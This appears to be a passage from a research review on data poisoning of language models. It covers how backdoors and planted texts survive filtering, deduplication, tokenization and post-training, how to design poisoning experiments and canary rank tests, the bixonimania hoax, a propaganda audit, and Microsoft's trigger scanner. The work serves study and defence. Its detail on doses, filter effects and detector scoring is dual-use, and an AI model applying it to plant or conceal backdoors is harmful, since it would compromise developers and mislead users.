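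The classifiers' training may explain this. DCLM's classifier learned to distinguish synthetic instructions and popular posts from a question-and-answer forum from ordinary web text, so it may prefer text formatted like a solved question. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from ratings of educational value. *Gaperon*'s learned from ratings of accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, which don't particularly favor that format.

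A developer that keeps only the 5% of documents that the DCLM classifier scores highest would therefore raise the share of such items about twentyfold. The 25 MMLU and GSM8K items make up 0.025% of the 100,000 documents before filtering. All 25 remain afterwards, making up 0.5% of the 5,000 documents left.

Filtering can raise the density of poisoned documents without raising the dose, the number of them a model trains on, because a filter cannot create copies. Suppose a pool of 2 trillion tokens contains 2,000 poisoned documents, all of which the classifier ranks in its top 5%. A developer trains on all 2,000 whether it uses the whole pool or only the top 5%. But if the developer can train on only 100 billion tokens, a random sample of the unfiltered pool would contain about 100 poisoned documents, while the filtered 100 billion would contain all 2,000. Filtering raises the dose in the second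 case because it determines which documents fill a fixed number of tokens.

The experiment covered only 35 items, and a neatly solved exam question is very different from a document that contains a strange trigger. All four classifiers may rank poisoned documents low. Testing this would take little computing, since scoring documents doesn't require training a new language model.

Developers might also filter less in future. Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models, trained for long enough, did best on unfiltered text, and they estimate that this could hold for a pool of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, but it is still a good reason to include a loosely filtered recipe.

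### Deduplication and rewriting

Deduplication affects poisoned documents only if they resemble each other. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a process that removes exact copies by comparing hashes (short codes computed from each text), then removes near-copies with MinHash, which estimates how much two texts overlap. This process would reduce a thousand copies of one text to a single document. Graf and colleagues included a deduplication step and found that it did not change how much planted text survived.

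Some recipes partly reverse deduplication. *Gaperon*'s English web data came from a corpus that had lost 80% of its text to deduplication, and the developers then sampled a document more often if it originally had more copies. A text with many copies would regain some of its weight under that recipe. No poisoning study seems to have measured this effect.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages containing planted text. Random characters meant to teach gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger for a backdoor about harmful requests in 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. A developer that trained only on rewritten text would lose most of the random characters and harmful-request triggers, so those backdoors would probably not transfer to its models, however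 many documents its filters kept.

### Tokenizer

A trigger may be one token in one developer's vocabulary and six in another's, because the vocabularies differ. The Hubble models use a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries instead of the 128,000 of the Llama design they follow, and Hu and colleagues used one of 151,669. A model can link the behaviour directly to a trigger that is a single token found almost nowhere else, but if the trigger splits into common tokens, the model must learn that only their combination matters.

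No study appears to have changed only the tokenizer in a poisoning experiment. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It planted canaries in the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which memorised those built from rare tokens more easily than those written by a model or built from random tokens. Training on a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured risk that it would leak. Which tokens are rare depends on the tokenizer, so a trigger that is easy to learn in one recipe could be harder to learn in another.

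### Order of the data

Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters, planting their texts only during a particular half or quarter of training. The finished model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that their German backdoor gradually weakened under clean training.

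Souly and colleagues also found that the model needed more poisoned samples in total when a single batch contained many of them. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training updates on poisoned samples to learn the backdoor, and dense batches spread the same samples over fewer updates. They don't expect realistic attacks to produce such dense batches.

The most realistic comparison is between a recipe that shuffles all its training text and one that, like many current recipes, ends with selected text that contains no poison. Based on evidence from Wei and colleagues, the second recipe should weaken the backdoor, though perhaps only slightly if the final phase is short.

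### Chat format and post-training

Each developer marks the turns of a conversation in its own way, so a model may learn a behavior from poisoned documents in one format but not show it in another. Hu and colleagues wrote some of their documents as conversations in 32 public formats, none of which their finished agents used. Those documents produced a much weaker backdoor than the team's other kind of document, but no model was trained on documents in the matching format, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the mismatch.

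Graf and colleagues planted claims about rival companies in three formats: as a labelled chat, as a question and answer, and without labels. Before fine-tuning, all three moved the largest model's preferences by 18 to 19 percentage points relative to a clean model. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the shifts were 2.6, 2.2 and −0.3 points. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the differences between formats could easily be noise.

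The loss from fine-tuning is much clearer. The table gives the shift for the labelled-chat format when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

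Larger models generally lost more of the effect here, but Hu and colleagues' larger models had stronger backdoors after post-training. The planted claims had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may have acted on them more directly than it would on a backdoor. The two teams also used different post-training, and nobody has put the same poisoned model through both.

### Forty-eight runs or twenty-four

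Seven factors with two options each would give 2⁷ = 128 recipes, or 384 runs with three seeds, but most of these runs are avoidable. Researchers can measure the effect of deduplication by counting the documents that survive it, without training anything. Chat format and post-training come after pretraining, so researchers can vary both on copies of one pretrained model. Based on the times Hu and colleagues report, a full round of post-training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3 chip-days, compared with about 30 for pretraining.

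Four factors remain, and the options might be these:

| Factor | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | English web text | English, French and code |
| Quality filter | DCLM classifier | *Gaperon*'s classifier |
| Tokenizer | About 50,000 entries | About 150,000 entries |
| Order | Shuffled throughout | Ends with selected clean text |

Testing every combination requires 2⁴ = 16 recipes, or 48 runs with three seeds each. Pretraining all 48 models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens apiece would take roughly 1,420 chip-days in total, about as much as Hu and colleagues' main experiment.

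This factorial design uses every run to estimate the effect of every factor. Half the runs use each tokenizer, for example, so comparing 24 runs with the other 24 estimates the tokenizer's effect. Hu and colleagues' three seeds for the file-path trigger at this size imply a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. The difference between two groups of 24 would then have a standard error of about 9 points, so an effect would need to be about 17 points to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing two recipes with three seeds each gives a standard error of 24 points, so only an effect of nearly 50 points would be convincing. These figures are rough because they rest on three models.

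A half-fraction design keeps the 8 of 16 recipes that have an even number of choices from the Option 2 column, and needs only 24 runs. Each option still appears in half of the recipes, but the standard error rises to about 12 points and some combined effects become inseparable. In these recipes, whenever the corpus and the filter come from the same column, so do the tokenizer and the order. If the backdoor works best in those cases, the filter might suit the corpus, or the tokenizer might interact with the order of the data, and these 24 runs can't show which. The same problem links corpus and tokenizer with filter and order, and corpus and order with filter and tokenizer. Each factor's own effect is also mixed with the joint effect of the other three, which researchers usually assume is small.

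Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, so a research group has already done work on the scale of either design. Mohri and colleagues use the standard approximation that a run's computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, the 48 runs would need about a fifth as much computation as the 72 models, because the largest of the 72 had 13 billion parameters.

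If each recipe gets one clean twin, the twins add 16 runs to the full design or 8 to the half-fraction. Training a separate model for each of three doses would raise the full design from 48 runs to 144 and the half-fraction from 24 to 72.

Putting several experiments into each run avoids most of this. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten at once, including two backdoors, in a model trained on 210 billion tokens. They reproduced the findings of five earlier studies and found that the experiments barely affected one another. Wei and colleagues also found little interference between the kinds of text they planted. A run could therefore contain five triggers, each with its own harmless sentence and its own dose, with one dose set to zero. The zero-dose trigger is a control. Rotating the doses among the triggers from run to run keeps an easily learned trigger from being mistaken for an effective dose.

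A model that has learned four backdoors, each pairing a strange string with a fixed sentence, might learn a fifth more readily, which would make low doses look more effective than they are. Neither study tested that many similar backdoors in one run, so some models should contain a single trigger for comparison. Each recipe should also keep its fully clean twin.

### The dose ratio

Comparing recipes by their attack success rate at a single dose can give almost any answer. Suppose success follows an S-shaped curve,

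success(*d*) = 1 / (1 + (D50 / *d*)⁴),

where *d* is the dose and D50 is the dose at which half of the triggered prompts produce the planted behaviour. Let D50 be 200 documents for recipe A and 600 for recipe B. At 350 documents, A's success rate is 90% and B's is 10%, which looks like a failure to transfer. At 2,000 documents both are above 99%, which looks like perfect transfer. At 50 documents neither reaches 1%.

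The ratio of the two D50 values does not depend on which dose the researchers choose. Here it is 600 / 200 = 3, so B needs three times as many documents as A for the same result. Someone who publishes one batch of poisoned documents for everyone would need to make it three times as large to affect B as well as A.

Estimating the D50 requires doses on both sides of the 50% point. Doses that double or quadruple at each step, for example from 50 to 3,200 documents, cover a wide range with few triggers. If a recipe is still below 50% at the highest dose, the researchers can report only a lower limit on its D50. This could easily happen with harder behaviours, such as Hu and colleagues' command with the rare-string trigger.

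Any cutoff for deciding whether a backdoor transfers between recipes is a convention, and the researchers should set it before they train the models. Ten is a reasonable limit for the ratio, since an author could plausibly publish ten times as much poisoned text as the most vulnerable recipe requires.

| Result | What the runs would have to show |
|---|---|
| Transfer | Every recipe reaches 50%, and the largest dose ratio is 10 or less |
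| Partial transfer | More than one recipe acquires the backdoor, but some need over ten times the dose or never reach 50% |
| No transfer | One recipe reaches 50%, and the others stay at the level of their clean twins even at the highest dose |

All three results assume that at least one recipe acquires the backdoor. If none does, the documents are too weak to test transfer. A finding of no transfer also needs a positive control for each recipe that didn't acquire the backdoor, such as a copy of its model fine-tuned directly on the trigger and its sentence. Without that control, the test may have missed a backdoor, perhaps because the prompts don't suit that model's chat format.

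### Adding the documents before the filter

If researchers add poisoned documents to data that has already been filtered, as the existing pretraining studies did, the dose ratio reflects only how readily each recipe learns and retains the backdoor. To include the effect of filtering, they can add the documents to the unfiltered pool and run each recipe's own filter.

If a filter keeps a fraction *k* of the poisoned documents, the dose needed before filtering is D50 / *k*. Suppose recipe A keeps half of them and recipe B keeps a tenth. With the earlier D50 values, A needs 200 / 0.5 = 400 documents before filtering and B needs 600 / 0.1 = 6,000. The ratio of B's dose to A's is 3 after filtering but 15 before it, which would change the verdict from transfer to partial transfer. Most of the difference between the recipes would come from their filters.

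Researchers can therefore save compute by running the documents through many filters to measure *k*, which requires no training, and using training runs to measure D50 after filtering. The calculation assumes that the surviving documents teach the backdoor as well as the removed ones. They may not, because a filter selects for particular kinds of writing, and Hu and colleagues' results show that the form of a document can make a very large difference. A few training runs with the documents added before the filter would test this assumption.

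Researchers could also start one step earlier, as Graf and colleagues did, by placing the fixed set of documents in stored web pages. This would not test whether a company's own crawler would have collected those pages.

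## Planting harmless marked text on the web and querying released models

To test companies' own crawlers, an experimenter puts harmless marked text on live web pages, waits for the companies to release new models, and then queries those models. The text has to get through each company's crawler, filters, pretraining and post-training, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how any of them work. A rebuilt pipeline can't test these steps for a frontier model.

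If the experimenter picks the text at random, the design also puts a known upper limit on the chance of wrongly concluding that a model trained on it. This limit holds for any model from any developer. Ordinary tests of whether a model trained on a text have no such limit.

### Why ordinary membership tests fall short

A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. Most tests look at the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. But a model can predict some texts well without having trained on them, so a low loss means little unless the tester knows what the loss would have been without training on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders cannot find this out for a large commercial model, because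 they would need to train it again without the text and have neither the training data nor the money to do so.

Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. A popular one is to compare the text with others published after the model's training data ends, which the model can't have seen. But the model may predict later texts worse simply because they mention later events. Using only texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike, but leaves very few texts to test. Some of the texts from just before the cutoff may also be missing from the training data, since a developer could have copied a news site a year before it collected the rest of its data.

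Another proposal for testing whether a model trained on a text is to compare the published version with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue against it with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. Its model would still predict the books better with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A tester would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the books.

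A canary avoids these problems if the experimenter draws it uniformly at random from a set of candidates and if publishing it changes nothing else on the web. A meaningless string that only crawlers are likely to read will normally meet the second condition.

### The rank test

Zhang, Das and colleagues credit Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with the idea of ranking a canary against the alternatives that the experimenter could have published instead. The test has four steps:

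1. Write *m* + 1 candidates of the same form, such as random strings of 20 characters.
2. Draw one at random and publish it. Keep the other *m* private.
3. When a company releases a model, give every candidate the same kind of score, for example the probability that the model assigns to the string.
4. Count the unpublished candidates that score at least as high as the published one, and compute

p = (1 + number of unpublished canaries scoring at least as high) / (*m* + 1).

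If the model never trained on the published canary, the draw had no influence on the model, and the *m* + 1 scores would have been the same whichever candidate the experimenter had published. Each candidate was equally likely to be drawn, so the published canary is one of the top *k* with probability *k*/(*m* + 1). This is also the chance of getting a p of *k*/(*m* + 1) or less when no scores are tied. Ties can only lower that chance, because the formula counts them against the published canary.

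This argument needs no assumption about the model or its training data. Some strings may be easier to predict than others, but the chance of drawing an easy one was no greater than the proportion of easy strings among the candidates.

With *m* = 999 unpublished canaries, the smallest possible p is 1/1,000, however well the model has memorised the text. p reaches this minimum when the published canary scores higher than all the others. If 9 unpublished canaries score at least as high, p is 10/1,000 = 0.01, and if 49 do, it is 0.05. For a model that never trained on the canary, p is typically about 0.5.

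The experimenter has to choose the score and the number of tests beforehand, because trying twenty scores and reporting the best one invalidates the guarantee. The unpublished canaries stop being private once the experimenter sends them to a company's chatbot, because the company may train later models on user conversations. The experimenter can draw new unpublished candidates for the next round of models by the same random procedure.

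### Eight developers at once

Studying cross-developer transfer means testing several companies' models, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With eight independent tests at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall significance level by the number of tests, so each developer's p-value must be at most 0.01 / 8 = 0.00125. The correction also holds when the tests are dependent, as they may be if all eight use the same candidates.

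Since p can't be smaller than 1/(*m* + 1), the experimenter needs

1/(*m* + 1) ≤ 0.00125, so *m* + 1 ≥ 800 and *m* ≥ 799.

To reach p ≤ 0.00125, the published canary must rank above all the unpublished ones if there are 799 or 999 of them. Even with 999, a single unpublished canary that matches or outranks it raises p to 0.002. With 7,999, up to nine may match or outrank it, since 10/8,000 is 0.00125. Adding unpublished canaries requires only more queries, so there is little reason to stop at 799.

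If three of the eight developers pass this stricter threshold, the experimenter can claim that the canary reached all three, with at most a 1% chance that any of them is a false alarm. An experimenter who only wants to show that two developers chosen beforehand both trained on the canary can use 0.01 for each. No correction is needed because that claim can be wrong only if a model that did not train on the canary passes by luck.

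### Random strings and look-alike letters

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested two markers that a rightholder could add to a collection of documents before publishing it. One is a random string at the end of each document. The published string often scored better than every unpublished alternative they sampled, so they measured the strength of detection by the number of standard deviations between its score and the alternatives' average. The string became easier to detect as they marked more documents, although the gains were small beyond about 200. Longer strings were also easier to detect, because the alternatives' scores varied less.

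When Wei, Wang and Jia added more unmarked training data, the marker got weaker in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed in one with 410 million. To find out what happens in a far larger model, they used hashes, which look like random strings and which programmers often post on question-and-answer sites. They collected frequent hashes from the part of BLOOM's training data that came from Stack Exchange, a network of such sites. BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters whose developers published most of its training data, so anyone can count how often each hash occurs there.

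Hashes that occurred at least 90 times were reliably detectable, meaning they were at least two standard deviations from random strings of the same format. A 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times was about ten standard deviations away, while 32-character hashes were strongly detectable only above 100 occurrences. Two long hashes were hard to detect despite many occurrences, because most of their copies were in a single document and so appeared in few training batches.

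Two standard deviations correspond to a false-positive rate of about 5%. Keeping the overall rate at 1% across eight developers requires about three standard deviations, so the test would probably need more than 90 copies. Wei, Wang and Jia also left open whether their markers survive post-training. The test needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and many companies don't provide them.

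The other marker replaces letters with characters that look the same but have different computer codes. A reader sees nothing unusual, but the tokenizer breaks the altered words into rare pieces. The stronger version uses a separate random pattern of replacements for each word, and it was about as detectable as a random string of 20 characters. It became harder to detect when several people marked their own documents this way. The model learned to expect altered spellings in general, so the unpublished patterns also scored well and the published one stood out less. Random strings hardly affected one another, presumably because there are so many possible strings that learning a few makes no difference to the rest.

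### Invented facts

A tester who can only read a chatbot's answers can ask it questions but can't measure the probability of a string. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how such a test could work in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, though they published nothing on the live web. They invented a dessert called Heritage Pie and drew its properties at random from lists of plausible options, making it an Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya. Another language model then wrote many different documents about it.

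They could not afford to train a large model from scratch, so they continued training OLMo 7B, which had already been trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, on 100 million more tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie. The model's scores for the facts in those documents were 5.4 standard deviations from its scores for versions with other ingredients or countries. After further training on general-knowledge questions, the gap was still 4.6. When they asked the model about the pie 100 times, it gave the right property in 76.5% of its answers on average, 15.78 standard deviations above random guessing.

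However, the documents came at the very end of the model's training and made up roughly half a percent of that last stretch. A web page would normally be a far smaller share of the data. When Cui and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch, the pie became harder to detect as they increased the training data from 100 million to 1 billion tokens. Documents with very different wording were also harder to learn from than repeated ones, but the difference nearly disappeared with enough documents.

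Drawing the answers at random keeps a question-and-answer test valid even if the model prefers some answers to others. A model that knows nothing about Heritage Pie might always guess that it comes from France, but if the experimenter drew the country from 50 options, that guess has a 1/50 chance of being right. A test with only one such property is too weak, because its p-value can't fall below 0.02. With four properties of 50 options each, a model that commits to one answer per question has about a 0.0023 chance of getting at least two right by luck, which is too high for the eight-developer threshold. The chance of getting at least three right is about 0.00003, which is low enough.

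People may believe and repeat invented facts, unlike random strings, and the model may then learn about the pie from pages the experimenter never wrote.

### Secrets that no page contains

Bouaziz and colleagues planted a marker that never appears in the published text. They drew a secret prompt and a secret response at random, then composed the published text so that training on it would push a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret. They wanted a marker that still works if a developer prevents its model from reciting training text.

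The tester gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly drawn token is on that list with probability about 1 in 2,457. The probability that all five tokens of a random response are on their lists is about 10⁻¹⁷. The reasoning is the same as in the rank test, except that the unpublished alternatives come from the vocabulary, so p can be tiny without a long list of private canaries.

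In a model with 360 million parameters, the secrets were detected with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁴ when the composed texts made up 0.003% of the training tokens. Publishing the secret itself worked even better. But Bouaziz and colleagues assume that whoever plants the text knows the developer's tokenizer and architecture. Outsiders can look these up for models with public weights but not for closed models, so the method is poorly suited to testing many companies' models with a single batch of text.

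| Marker | What the tester needs from the model | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Token probabilities | Hashes reliably detectable in BLOOM from about 90 occurrences | Many chatbots give no probabilities |
| Look-alike letters | Token probabilities | About as strong as a 20-character random string | Different people's markers weaken one another |
| Invented facts | Answers in plain text | 76.5% correct answers from OLMo 7B | Other people may repeat the facts |
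| Indirect secrets | The 20 likeliest next tokens | p below 10⁻⁵⁵ in a model trained from scratch | Requires the tokenizer and architecture |

No experiment has compared all of these in the same models. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) compares rare words, invented phrases, unusual word order, distinctive claims and identifiers in program code, but it ran all 36,000 trials in a simulator and trained no language models. Weinberg assumed a strength for each marker, with word order the weakest and invented phrases and code the strongest. The simulated AUC, the probability that a model trained on the marker scores higher than one that was not, ranged from 0.875 for word order to 0.903 for code. The markers ranked in almost the same order as their assumed strengths, so the results mostly repeat the assumptions. Weinberg names tests on real models as the next step.

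### Canaries that change each other's readings

An experimenter may want to publish several canaries in different numbers of copies, to learn how many copies a company's model needs. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, found that such canaries can distort each other's readings. They fine-tuned models on examples that each contained an invented customer record with a random four-digit code, then ranked the true code among all 10,000 possible codes. Their measure, exposure, is

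exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

A code that ranks first has an exposure of log₂ 10,000, or 13.29, and one in the middle has an exposure of 1.

In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29 when other canaries appeared more often. The typical canary therefore moved from about 970th place to first, even though it still appeared only four times. In a rank test against all the other codes, its p-value would have fallen from about 0.1 to 0.0001.

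This interference does not make the rank test produce false alarms. If one canary never reached the training data but others of the same format did, the model may become more familiar with the format. That familiarity helps the missing canary no more than it helps the unpublished ones, provided the experimenter leaves the published canaries out of the comparison. The interference does affect estimates of how many copies are needed for detection. An experimenter who plants canaries at 10, 100 and 1,000 copies might detect the 10-copy one and conclude that 10 copies are enough, when it would have been undetectable without the others.

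The strength of this effect on the live web is unknown. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, and their canaries took up much more of the training data than planted web pages would. Even with four copies each, their 64 canaries made up 256 of 10,003 examples, or 2.6%. *Hubble* found little interference between its planted texts in pretraining, as did Bordt and Pawelczyk.

Timing also complicates comparisons between companies. In these experiments, whether late copies had more effect than early ones depended on how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning. With a constant learning rate, eight copies near the end of fine-tuning gave a median exposure of 13.29, against 3.68 for eight copies near the beginning. With a learning rate that fell towards zero, the late copies gave 1.32 and the early ones 8.76.

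### From presence to a trigger and a response

All the markers above except the indirect secrets are presence canaries. A positive result shows that the text reached training and left a trace, which covers the first three of the five steps from web page to backdoor and a small part of the fourth. It does not show that the model would learn to respond to a trigger. BLOOM assigns certain hashes a higher probability than random strings, but this does not make it behave in any special way when a user types one.

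A conditional canary tests whether a model has learned to give a particular response to a trigger. The experimenter picks a trigger and a harmless response at random, for example a nonsense word and a fixed sentence about a lighthouse, and publishes web pages in which the sentence follows the word. After a model is released, the experimenter has to establish that it learned the sentence from these pages and that it produces the sentence because of the trigger.

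Suppose the experimenter drew the sentence at random from 1,000 candidates and the trigger from 100. The experimenter sends each developer's model 20 prompts containing the published trigger and searches the answers for all 1,000 sentences. If only the published sentence appears, p is 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the 20 prompts with each of the 99 unpublished triggers, which takes 1,980 more queries. If the sentence appears more often after the published trigger than after any other, p for the link between trigger and sentence is 0.01. If it appears just as often after the other triggers, the model has learned the sentence but not its link to the trigger.

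The prompts must not contain the response. In experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, some models were trained on examples in which each code appeared in both the customer's message and the answer. These models copied any new code in the message but remembered almost none of the old ones when the message left them out. A tester who quotes part of the planted page could easily mistake such copying for a learned response.

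Planting a presence canary and a trigger in the same pages would make a failure easier to interpret. If a company's model recognises the presence canary but does not respond to the trigger, the pages probably reached training, but the model either did not learn the rule or lost it in post-training. The two might affect each other, so some pages should carry only one.

The secrets of Bouaziz and colleagues are close to a conditional canary because they pair a random prompt with a random response. In the comparison with other markers, though, the prompt was 256 random tokens and the response was one token. A backdoor's trigger is a small part of an otherwise normal request and sets off a whole behaviour, so it may be harder or easier to learn than a secret. *Gaperon*'s language-switching triggers are closer to a real backdoor, but neither they nor the secrets had to get through a company's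 crawler and filters.

### The bixonimania experiment

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania and planted it on the web. Its supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, caused by too much screen time. The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work that has not been peer reviewed. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarizes *Nature*'s main findings.

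In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes how she planned the hoax. She knew that developers rely on Common Crawl, so she mentioned the disease in several places and gave the papers an invented author at an invented university. She also made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The author's name means roughly "lying loser", one paper included a statement that all of it was made up, and the acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The team consulted physicians and patients beforehand to limit harm.

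Chatbots were repeating the claims within weeks. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* also names the search engine Perplexity. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to descriptions of symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

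Three researchers at a medical institute in India also cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal published by Springer Nature, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026), an article on an opinion blog. Their paper presented the disease as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made it more credible to the chatbots. The journal retracted the paper after *Nature* contacted it, and the notice mentioned "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server has removed both preprints. Tangermann reports that ChatGPT remained inconsistent in 2026, telling *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up and, a few days later, that it was real.

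Osmanovic Thunström intended to show how text travels from Common Crawl into language models, but the speed of the result suggests that at least some of the early answers came from retrieval. For a page from early 2024 to reach a chatbot through training by April, it would have had to be crawled, used in training and included in a released model within a few months. There were also only two preprints, two blog posts and a few other mentions, fewer than the 12 copies of the hash that BLOOM memorized so well, though a fact may be easier to memorize than a hash. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots take in live information from the internet. Asking the models the same questions without web access would have helped to distinguish training from retrieval.

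The team didn't pick the disease's name at random from a set of otherwise unpublished names, so the experiment can't give a p-value. This matters most for the questions that named the disease, because a chatbot may invent an explanation for any medical-sounding word. Asking about several hundred unpublished invented diseases would have shown how often that happens. The answers to questions that described symptoms instead are stronger evidence, because a chatbot is unlikely to come up with the disease's name by chance.

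Nobody can repeat the test with the word "bixonimania" because it now has its own Wikipedia page and plenty of press coverage. A new model may be able to describe it without having trained on any of the 2024 pages.

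## Searching released models for backdoors already there

Outsiders can also search models that companies have already released for backdoors that somebody else planted. This adds nothing to the web or to anyone's training data, so it can't spread an invented disease to readers or chatbots. It tests the models people actually use, after whatever collection, filtering and post-training their developers applied. It is also the only one of the three designs that could uncover a real attack, such as one that put poisoned documents into several companies' training data two years ago. The other two, rebuilding a pipeline and planting a canary, can show only the effects of material that researchers added themselves.

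Searching is easier for someone who has already found a suspect text, because they can test one model after another for signs of it. Without one, they have to find a trigger that could be almost any string or situation. Most research on detecting backdoors concerns unknown triggers, and it usually examines one model at a time.

### Testing models for a known text

DFRLab's April 2026 audit started with sources already under suspicion, mainly the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models' answers. It checked whether text from these sources was in Common Crawl, and then whether a model had learned it.

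DFRLab took the list of pages that the English-language Pravda site publishes for crawlers and looked the site up in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of its articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of its 2 billion items. DFRLab still expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training data.

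The audit could not show whether any model had learned the Pravda articles, because Llama 3.1 405B Base has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and most of the articles are newer. DFRLab used this older model because companies rarely release large models without post-training, which tends to hide what a model would otherwise recite. Because of the cutoff, DFRLab tested older propaganda, with the mixed results described earlier. The RT article that the model completed repeated a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine.

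Common Crawl captured articles from the Chinese network Glassbridge without their text, but the network's sites also carry paid press releases, which load without a script. The model completed one of these almost word for word, a release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War. It also recalled phone numbers and addresses from other releases. A crawler can therefore miss most of a network's propaganda and still collect some of its pages.

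DFRLab's evidence on the Pravda network shows only that the network's text has reached an archive that many developers use, though DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised the training data of language models. The results for the other texts come from one model from one developer, so they don't show whether the effect transfers between developers' models. That model may also have learned those texts from pages DFRLab didn't count, since companies distribute press releases so that other sites will republish them.

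Researchers could run the same completion test on OLMo models, whose training data is public. They could look up which suspect pages are in that data and count how many of those pages the model can complete. This would show how often a model trains on a text without memorising it, which DFRLab could not determine for Llama.

If suspect pages paired a particular string with a particular response instead of spreading propaganda, a tester could send that string to every company's chatbot with web access turned off and look for the response. The tester needs only the chatbots' answers, so this works on closed models too. It is the easiest direct test of whether the same backdoor appears in different developers' models, but someone must first have found the poisoned pages.

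### The size of the search for an unknown trigger

A tokenizer with 32,000 entries, fewer than many have, allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, far too many to try. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also lists triggers that are not fixed strings, including the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions and a situation that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model with such a trigger in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a different agent. For example, the trigger in Hu and colleagues' backdoor is a file path that occurs in the work of an agent that runs commands.

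Researchers therefore look for side effects of a backdoor that they can notice without knowing the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

The best-known recent method comes from a Microsoft team. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that a model often memorises the examples that taught it a backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

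1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with something resembling a message from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each next token.
2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
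3. Score candidate triggers. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of three general prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. Test the ten candidates. It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A candidate that makes the model answer them all in much the same way is probably a working trigger.

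For backdoors with a fixed response, the score in the third step is

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence.

Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. When the team's backdoored models processed the words of the prompt, they gave very little weight to the trigger, as if handling it separately. A real trigger therefore has a low attention term.

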